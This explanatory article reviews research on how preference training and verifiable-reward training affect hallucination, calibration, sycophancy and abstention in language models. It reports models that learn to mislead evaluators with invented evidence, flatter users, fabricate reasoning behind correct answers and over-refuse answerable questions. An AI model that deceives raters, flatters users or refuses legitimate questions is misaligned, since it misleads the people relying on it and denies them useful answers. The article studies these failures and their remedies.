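RLHF seems to have left GPT-4's overall knowledge about the same. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of its exam tests on the model before and after RLHF, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions, with SAT maths falling from 91.4% to 86.2% and the US law school admission test rising from 67% to 72%.

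Training on human preferences made models' calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report for the finding that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves.

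The arithmetic of the reward makes this unsurprising. The policy that earns the highest reward after the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

probability under the starting model × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers 50% of the time, and contractors prefer the first one 57% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.3. With β at 0.1, the first answer becomes e³, or about 20, times as probable as the second, so the policy gives it about 95% of the time. If the contractors were choosing on style, the first answer is still right only half the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves the policy in this direction.

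The damage to calibration may be partly superficial. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick experiment on an RLHF model that looked very badly calibrated. The researchers raised its temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly over the options without changing their order. On a two-option question, this lowers a 99% probability to 86%. The same setting largely repaired calibration on several unrelated tests. This suggests that the model's probabilities still carried information about which answers were doubtful, although the researchers caution that more intensive training might distort them in ways that a temperature change could not fix.

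RLHF is not the only suspected cause of overconfidence. The format of a conversation seems to account for some of it. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own earlier output than when the same answer comes from a user, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

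### Why Schulman expected reinforcement learning to help

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT and WebGPT, made the case for reinforcement learning in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder. He compared a pretrained model to a store of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers out of it. If the model has already stored "sci-fi", training it to answer "What is the genre of Star Wars?" teaches it to report a stored fact. But if it hasn't stored the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to give that title teaches it to answer even when it has no stored fact to report.

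Adding examples of "I don't know" doesn't solve this, because the person writing them can't see which facts the model has stored. Schulman thought imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but not when to express it. With reinforcement learning, guessing gets a high reward on questions the model usually gets right and a low reward on those it usually gets wrong, so nobody has to identify them in advance. He thought models could already estimate, at least on simple questions, whether they could answer correctly, so training could build on that ability.

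The experiments by Gekhman and colleagues partly support the first half of this argument, though Kaplan and colleagues explain the errors differently. The second half depends on a reward that can identify wrong answers, and Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's did this poorly. Its reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer but didn't usefully measure how much better or more correct the preferred answer was, and the contractors often lacked the information to verify a claim. He said RLHF optimises for "what's convincing, what sounds right".

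If contractors know a person's birthday, 95% of them might prefer the right date to "I don't know", and 95% might prefer "I don't know" to a wrong date. The formula that converts preferences into rewards would then score a right date about 2.9 points above "I don't know" and a wrong date about 2.9 points below it, so the policy should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. The same preferences would give the same threshold for the weight limit of a lift, because the rewards reflect how consistently people choose, not how much harm an error does. If the contractors can't check the date and 73% of them prefer any date to "I don't know", every date, right or wrong, scores one point more than abstaining, and the best policy is always to guess. For this reason, later researchers have tried replacing the contractor with an answer key or an automatic fact-checker.

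### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches a model to persuade its raters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could see the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with programming experience for the second, and paid them more for correct decisions.

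The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. In place of a reward model for programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, since they had found that people check programs in roughly this way.

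In all three cases, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after training, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

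The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, some of it nonsensical. After training, the evidence it invented was more plausible. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found a good reason why the question-answering model had not become more accurate. The software cut each passage off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not see the passage. The policy therefore could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training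 could improve only the argument the policy gave for its answer.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer set-up but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text evidently mattered a great deal. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means some of the original effect depended on the older model or its prompting.

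The original researchers defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that reinforcement learning software commonly shortens long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point fairly describes some human feedback, but their paper mentioned neither choice and presented its results as what standard RLHF produces.

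The critique covers only part of the evidence, because Chandna and colleagues retrained one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if those flaws accounted for most of the effect. The experiment is therefore best read as showing what RLHF does when the reward can't detect errors. It is a poor guide to how often that happens in a well-run training process.

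### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A sycophantic model will confirm whatever date the user suggests, or drop a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found this behaviour in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and traced it to the preference data. Both the human raters and the reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a truthful one.

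Sycophancy was still a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users extravagantly and congratulated one who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has led released products to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on the judgements of paid annotators.

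Tests of finished models still find frequent sycophancy. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford, reported it in 58% of cases across versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although that figure includes cases in which the model switched to a correct answer under pressure from the user. On BrokenMath, which presents models with plausible but false mathematical claims, the best model went along with them 29% of the time. Neither result shows how much preference training contributed, because these models had several kinds of training.

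Researchers have proposed reducing sycophancy by changing the training data or the reward. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced it in 2023 by fine-tuning on a small set of artificial examples in which the model disagrees with a user's false statement. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analysed how RLHF amplifies a bias towards agreement in the preference data, and derived a penalty that subtracts this bias from the reward. Developers now also publish sycophancy results when they release a model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google made a similar claim for Gemini 3 without giving figures. These are the companies' own measurements, and they don't separate the effect of better preference data from the effects of other changes in training.

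## Why can rewarding correct answers increase hallucination?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an answer key instead of people's preferences, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. Developers use RLVR mainly to train reasoning models, which write out their working (a chain of thought) before giving a final answer. The check usually covers only the final answer.

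Rewarding correct answers can encourage false statements in two ways. First, as in accuracy tests, declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer, so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. Second, a correct final answer earns the full reward however the model arrived at it. For example, a model asked whether Adam Tauman Kalai was born in the first half of the year might invent a birthday of 20 August and answer "no". The answer is correct because his birthday is in autumn, so training raises the probability of every token that led to it, including the invented date.

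*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) argues that the reward also makes training unstable. If the model rarely finds the right answer, most attempts produce no update, and the occasional success produces a large one. When 1% of attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the update is about ten times its average. The model has to keep trying varied answers, most of them wrong, to find the rare correct ones. If it settles on a single wrong answer, it earns 0 every time and gets no signal to change.

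This is a better explanation of why RLVR fails to remove errors than of why it would add them. Only the point about varied answers predicts new false statements, and only if the model must keep exploring. The effect on abstention is easier to test.

### Maths problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested for this effect using maths problems that can't be solved. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, alter competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition ambiguous. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged about 87% of the alterations correct. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model being tested didn't know the answer.

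In one problem, someone erases one number from a set of consecutive positive integers starting at 1, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version omits the starting number. After ordinary RLVR, a model made this version solvable by adding its own condition, that the set had 18 numbers, and answered 37. That answer fits the stated conditions, but so does 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69.

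Four small open models all refused less often after training on about 40,000 ordinary problems. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Every training problem had an answer, so the models were never rewarded for saying "I don't know."

They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. A response earned a reward of 1 only if it was "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem or the correct answer to one of the others. The table compares ordinary RLVR with training on this mixture. SelfAware consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

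| Model | Refusals, altered maths problems | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. Training with 10% unanswerable problems lowered the models' accuracy by between 3 and 10 percentage points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, but by only 1 or 2 points on a harder set of olympiad problems. Larger shares reduced accuracy more. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

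Song and colleagues take the SelfAware result as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. This is hard to confirm because they didn't test the models on answerable factual questions. A model that refused nearly every question outside maths would also score 99% on SelfAware.

The fix also doesn't cover the birthday question. Someone knows Kalai's birthday, so a developer would put the date in the answer key and mark the question as answerable. "I don't know" would then earn 0, even from a model that had never seen the date. Teaching a model to decline such questions requires rewarding it for abstaining on questions that have an answer.

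### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng found that six reasoning models did markedly worse than six non-reasoning counterparts on three hallucination tests. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found no such general pattern. Both teams tested DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same developer, and came to opposite conclusions.

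| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall obscure facts | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Recall trivia | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA | Answer truthfully in Chinese | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval | Pick the correct one of two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |

Yao and colleagues ran the first two tests, and Li and Ng ran the other three. R1 seems better at recalling facts and worse at rejecting false claims. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to a faulty reasoning step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that reasoning helps on complex tasks but can increase hallucination on simple ones. R1's trivia results don't fit that pattern, since trivia questions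 need little reasoning.

The training recipe also affects recall accuracy. Yao and colleagues sorted reasoning models into three groups by how they were trained. The first group had SFT on long worked solutions, then RLVR. All four of these models, including R1, were more accurate than their counterparts on both recall tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Three models had RLVR without the SFT stage, and all of them lost accuracy on TriviaQA. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost the most, falling from 45.4% to 15.5%. The remaining models had only SFT on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, a method known as distillation. Each model's average accuracy on the two tests fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

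Yao and colleagues describe two behaviors behind the losses. Some models repeated the same flawed idea in different words, and some gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. This mismatch was a particular problem for models trained without the SFT stage, which had learned the format of reasoning but not how to connect the reasoning to the answer.

Four of the six reasoning models in Li and Ng's comparison were distilled, so they had not been trained with RLVR themselves. Distilled models tended to do worse in both studies. Some of the scores are suspiciously low, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would get about 50%, so it probably often failed to give a usable choice. OpenAI's o1 beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests, although OpenAI later reported more hallucination from o3 than from o1.

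Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so a lower score could mean that a model gave more wrong answers or that it declined to answer more often. Most of the pairs in both studies also differ in several ways, including their training data. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of the full recipe as still debated.

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a cleaner comparison, in which two models start from the same point, differ in one specified change, and take the same tests. The change had to improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, each by more than a margin fixed in advance. None of the sources established this. They stress that the question remains open and that this result is not evidence that training is harmless.

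In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly than most, and their results suggest the opposite. They trained three small models with ordinary GRPO and compared each with the same model before this training. Scores improved on all four maths tests and all three hallucination tests. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA rose from 45.9% to 54.5%. The training set contained 2,000 factual questions alongside about 8,000 maths problems, so the result may not hold for training on maths alone. But it does show that rewarding correct answers need not make a model less accurate about facts.

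### Following instructions and sticking to the facts

A model can give a correct answer but invent its reasons. This matters in content moderation, where a reviewer may want to know why a model flagged a post. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content breaks the company's rules. Each prompt contained the relevant policy, the content and the steps to follow. The model had to write out its reasoning before labeling the content.

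When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the correct label, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors also fell, but the researchers consider this largely an artefact of the shorter reasoning, which contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The model had become no better at basing its decisions on the policy. The researchers had also left out the KL penalty, which would have discouraged such a large departure from the starting model, because their models scored better without it.

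They then compared two training methods, RLVR alone and SFT followed by RLVR. With RLVR alone, the model followed instructions badly, drifting off topic and ignoring the required steps. With SFT first, it kept to the required structure but made more unsupported claims about the policy. It wrote plausible, well-organised explanations for the label that would earn the reward, whether or not the policy supported them. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged both kinds of error, and a specialised fact-checking model also judged the factual ones.

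This seems to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues, whose most accurate reasoning models had SFT before RLVR. But Yao and colleagues graded short final answers drawn from memory, while Liu and colleagues graded explanations against a policy in the prompt. A model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, because both rewards depend on the answer, not the explanation. Skipping SFT is also tempting for a company with few expert labels, because Liu and colleagues found that RLVR with a few hundred examples often matched SFT with tens of thousands.

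As part of their remedy, they had a language model score the reasoning against a rubric based on the policy. Judging an explanation is harder than checking a label, because moderation has nothing like the compiler that checks a program.

### Checking the reasoning against evidence

If the trouble is that nobody checks the reasoning, an obvious repair is to check it. Li and Ng do this with factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO). Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A verifier model compares every sentence of the reasoning with the passages and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward is:

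reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 + average score of the sentences

Suppose a correct answer follows four sentences, and the passages support two of them and contradict one. The average sentence score is 0.25, so the reward is 1.25. A wrong answer reached through four supported sentences earns 1, and a correct answer reached through four contradicted sentences earns 0.

FSPO also changes which parts of an answer become more probable. In ordinary GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for contradicted sentences in an answer that did better than its group, and for supported sentences in one that did worse. The invented birthday of 20 August would then become less probable even though the answer "no" was correct.

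After this training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, more than doubled to 75.5%. A model could raise its average by padding its reasoning with true but useless sentences, but the answers stayed about as long as with ordinary GRPO. HaluEval scores improved with up to 2,000 factual questions but were lower with 4,000 or 8,000.

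Comparing FSPO with the untrained model doesn't separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning in general. Li and Ng also report that FSPO outperforms ordinary GRPO on the same data, but Hu and colleagues found a much smaller and less consistent advantage when they reran both methods on their three models. FSPO beat GRPO in six of nine comparisons on hallucination tests, by at most 3.6 points. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 5.4 points lower with FSPO than with GRPO.

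Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, combine a similar check with a reward for declining. GPT-4o-mini breaks the reasoning into separate claims and checks each against a knowledge base. The total reward has three parts:

reward = format (1 if valid, −1 if not) + answer (2 if correct, 1 if declined, −1 if wrong) + share of claims supported

Leaving aside the format and the claims, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than two-thirds sure of its answer. At exactly two-thirds, the expected reward for guessing is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1, the same as for declining.

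Training with KnowRL cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions from 78.0% to 57.7%. The entire drop came from refusals, which doubled from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after, so about 97% of the answers it gave after training were wrong. Its scores on reasoning tests, averaged over five runs, stayed about the same or rose slightly.

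To see which part of the reward mattered, Ren and colleagues trained the same model with different combinations.

| Reward | Wrong, SimpleQA | Declined, SimpleQA | Wrong, Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and claims | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% |
| All three parts | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% |
| All three, but −1 for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% |

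Most of the benefit came from rewarding refusals. Without the answer reward, checking claims produced more wrong answers than the format reward alone. Adding the check to the answer reward reduced errors by 3 points on SimpleQA, or nine questions, but increased them by 17 points on the Chinese version. When a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer, refusals rose early in training, then fell sharply as the model learned to guess. With TruthRL, which rewards refusals without checking the reasoning, 61.0% of SimpleQA answers were wrong in the same experiment, close to KnowRL's result.

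### Getting known facts wrong

FSPO and KnowRL need an outside source of facts. Hu and colleagues argue that many reasoning errors can be corrected without one, because the model already knows the fact it gets wrong. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems from a dataset that they also used for maths training. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model found the faulty step and classified it as a factual error or a conflict with the context. It then rewrote each factual error as a separate question. If Qwen could answer that question, the researchers concluded that the surrounding reasoning had misled it.

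The model got 66.3% of the problems right. In 22.8%, it got a fact wrong that it could state correctly when asked about it in isolation, compared with 3.8% in which it lacked the knowledge. A second judge model produced similar proportions. In another test, the researchers added irrelevant conditions to GSM8K problems without changing the answers, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%. But the 22.8% and 3.8% figures come from problems where the main difficulty is reasoning. For questions about obscure birthdays, missing knowledge would presumably account for far more of the errors.

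Their method, step-level self-consistency GRPO (SSC-GRPO), reuses the answers that GRPO already samples for each question, eight in this case. The model compares each reasoning step with the other seven answers and records 1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and 0 for neither. Comparisons with answers that reached the correct result have a weight of 0.8, and the rest have a weight of 0.2. If a step agrees with three correct answers and contradicts one wrong answer, its consistency score is 3 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.2.

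The method then uses the scores to adjust each step's advantage. A step whose consistency is one standard deviation above its answer's average gets 1.05 times the usual advantage if the answer did better than its group, and 0.95 times the usual penalty if the answer did worse. The adjustment never exceeds 20%, so the method changes GRPO only slightly. Training collapsed when the researchers removed the scaling and the limit.

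After training, the share of problems with errors about known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9%, while the share with knowledge gaps barely changed. SSC-GRPO scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO in all nine comparisons on the hallucination tests. These small gains required about 40% more training time.

The method depends on the model's ability to judge its own steps. When the two Qwen models reported a contradiction, GPT-4.1 agreed only 71% to 76% of the time. More fundamentally, consistent answers can still be wrong. If all eight answers wrongly place Kalai's birthday on 15 June, the step that states the date will still get a high consistency score.

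## Can a reward teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should?

Wei and colleagues designed TruthRL to discourage guessing by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. In their main tests, this scoring cut wrong answers by more than half, mostly because the models declined questions they would otherwise have got wrong. Other teams that repeated the training also saw errors fall sharply, but some of their models also gave many fewer correct answers or stopped answering altogether.

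### Three rewards instead of two

TruthRL uses GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group. Suppose the model answers the birthday question four times, with three wrong dates and one "I don't know". The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong date gets −0.58. Wei and colleagues compared this reward with a binary one, which gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. With the binary reward, all four advantages would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

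TruthRL encourages abstention only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in a group. "I don't know" earns 0, so its advantage is positive only when the group's mean reward is negative. With two right dates, one wrong date and one "I don't know", the mean is 0.25 and the abstention's advantage is −0.30. With one right date, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", the abstention gets +0.30, although the right date gets far more, at +1.51. Wei and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to say that any group with a correct answer discourages abstention.

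### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns a points. A model with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) × L if it answers. This is greater than a when:

p > (a + L) ÷ (1 + L)

When a is zero, this threshold is the same as the one Kalai and colleagues use for penalties in tests. TruthRL uses L = 1 and a = 0, which gives a threshold of 50%. Different rewards can produce the same threshold. For example, a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining and a penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining both give 75%.

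Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three abstention rewards and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Abstained | Wrong | Correct | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 74% |
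| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% | 76% |

Abstention rises with the threshold, as it should. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it from 50% to 75% reduced errors by another 3.6 points, but correct answers fell by 6.1 points. The last row suggests that the model didn't follow the rule closely. If it had answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right, clearly more than 75% of its answers should have been right.

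Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best, because it gave the highest truthfulness score, which also counts an abstention as 0. If the score counted an abstention as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would come first, by about 52 to 49.

Studies disagree about how well an abstention reward controls how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports direct and effective control on maths problems, with moderate rewards working best. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL on factual questions with different abstention rewards and found that the share of questions it answered barely changed.

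Stating the threshold in the prompt doesn't seem to solve this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites two studies. In one, reinforcement learning left a model's decisions insensitive to a stated threshold. In the other, a single model trained with stated penalties responded to them only weakly. Models that were each trained for one penalty did better, but that approach would require training a new model for every use.

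### R-Tuning and its labels

The main alternative to using a reward is supervised fine-tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A variant replaces the answer to an uncertain question with an expression of uncertainty.

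The original paper scored R-Tuning from 0 to 100 on whether the model's most confident answers were correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary SFT. The gains were less reliable on subjects outside the training data. On such subjects from ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 without it.

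Later researchers often use a variant of R-Tuning. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target answer only if all 256 were wrong. Their "R-Tuning" results are therefore for a different method from the one that Zhang, Diao and colleagues mainly tested.

These labels can make a model decline questions it could answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two causes. Questions that look alike to the model can have opposite labels, as when it knows one person's birthday but not another's. The labels also go out of date because fine-tuning changes what the model knows, and a question it has learned to answer is still labeled "I don't know".

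Wei and colleagues had a similar problem when they added such labels to TruthRL. They gave 1 point for abstaining on any question the model had failed 256 times, and the average truthfulness score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model changes. Methods that learn from answers collected in advance also did worse than TruthRL. With DPO, 51.1% of answers were wrong on average, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. Repeating DPO with fresh answers lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

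### Errors avoided and answers lost

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, then tested both models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require the model to combine several facts. The prompt always told the models to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain, so they could abstain even before this training. The table gives the average share of wrong and correct answers over the four sets.

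| Model | Retrieved documents | Before training: wrong / correct | R-Tuning: wrong / correct | TruthRL: wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 61.4% / 22.7% | 11.3% / 9.8% | 12.9% / 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% / 32.1% | 33.5% / 19.9% | 20.5% / 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 46.5% / 38.6% | 35.6% / 37.7% | 14.6% / 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 54.1% / 37.7% | 48.8% / 40.1% | 18.8% / 44.4% |

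R-Tuning gave Qwen the lowest error rate without documents, but it also removed more than three times as many correct answers as TruthRL. R-Tuning lowered the error rate by 50.1 points and the rate of correct answers by 12.9 points, removing 3.9 errors for each correct answer lost. TruthRL lowered them by 48.5 and 4.1 points, removing 11.8 errors for each correct answer lost.

Random abstention is a useful baseline for these ratios. The untrained Qwen model gave 2.7 wrong answers for each correct one, so withholding answers at random would have avoided 2.7 errors for each correct answer lost. R-Tuning did only a little better. For Llama without documents, R-Tuning avoided 1.6 errors for each correct answer lost, about the same as random abstention, while TruthRL avoided about 30. TruthRL's ratio is unstable because it lowered Llama's accuracy by only about 1 point, but the difference between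 the methods is still very large.

TruthRL's loss of correct answers looks larger when it is compared with a model trained only to be accurate. The same reinforcement learning with the binary reward raised Qwen's accuracy without documents to 28.6%, with 70.6% of answers wrong. Compared with that model, TruthRL avoided 5.8 errors for each correct answer lost. For Llama with documents, TruthRL's 44.4% accuracy was better than the untrained model's but well below the 52.2% reached with the binary reward.

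### Better abstention or better answers?

For Qwen without documents, the entire net drop in wrong answers came from abstention. Wrong answers fell by 48.5 points, abstentions rose by 52.6 points, and correct answers also fell. For Llama with documents, wrong answers fell by 35.3 points and correct answers rose by 6.7 points, so additional correct answers accounted for about a fifth of that drop.

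On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, correct ones rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, and abstentions rose by only 4 points. By contrast, on hard questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest.

Totals like these can hide changes in both directions, since a model may correct one answer while abstaining on another it used to get right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore tracked individual questions through the training of three models on three question sets. They compared TruthRL with a filter that lets the untrained model answer every question, then withholds some answers based on a separate confidence estimate. The filter was set to withhold as many answers as TruthRL declined to give.

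When answers were withheld using a simple estimate based on the probability of the answer, 59.5% of them were wrong. With semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, 84.6% were wrong. The untrained model had got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, so TruthRL was no better than a semantic entropy filter at choosing when to abstain. Its remaining advantage came from better answers. For every 100 questions it still answered, it got about five more right than the untrained model had.

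Zhang, Wang and colleagues then combined the two steps by training the models with a binary reward and afterwards withholding doubtful answers, using a small classifier based on the model's internal activity. When the systems being compared answered the same number of questions, their method's average error rate on those answers was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. Its accuracy advantage over TruthRL is slight, since it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. A larger, practical advantage is that a developer can change the threshold for withholding answers without retraining the model.

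### When the model stops answering

The most direct replication of TruthRL had mixed results. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. They also tested their own method, KARL, which changes the reward according to whether the model can answer the question. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama: wrong / correct | Qwen: wrong / correct |
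|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% / 38.7% | 44.5% / 23.0% |
| Binary reward | 43.7% / 56.3% | 63.0% / 37.0% |
| R-Tuning | 18.4% / 24.8% | 3.3% / 9.3% |
| TruthRL's reward | 11.5% / 34.9% | 5.1% / 11.9% |
| KARL | 16.7% / 42.7% | 24.2% / 26.3% |

TruthRL's reward again worked well for Llama, avoiding about 11.5 errors for each correct answer lost, but it avoided only 3.5 for Qwen. Qwen abstained on 83.0% of questions and lost almost half of its correct answers, although it learned to answer 37.0% correctly when trained with the binary reward.

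A model can learn to abstain on every question, which Gao and colleagues call the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, and in those groups abstaining gets a positive advantage. The model may therefore learn to abstain before it finds the answers it could give. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the model gets no signal to help it recover. With 64 questions per training step, their model ended up abstaining on everything. Wei and colleagues also used a batch size of 64 without reporting this outcome, so batch size can't be the whole explanation.

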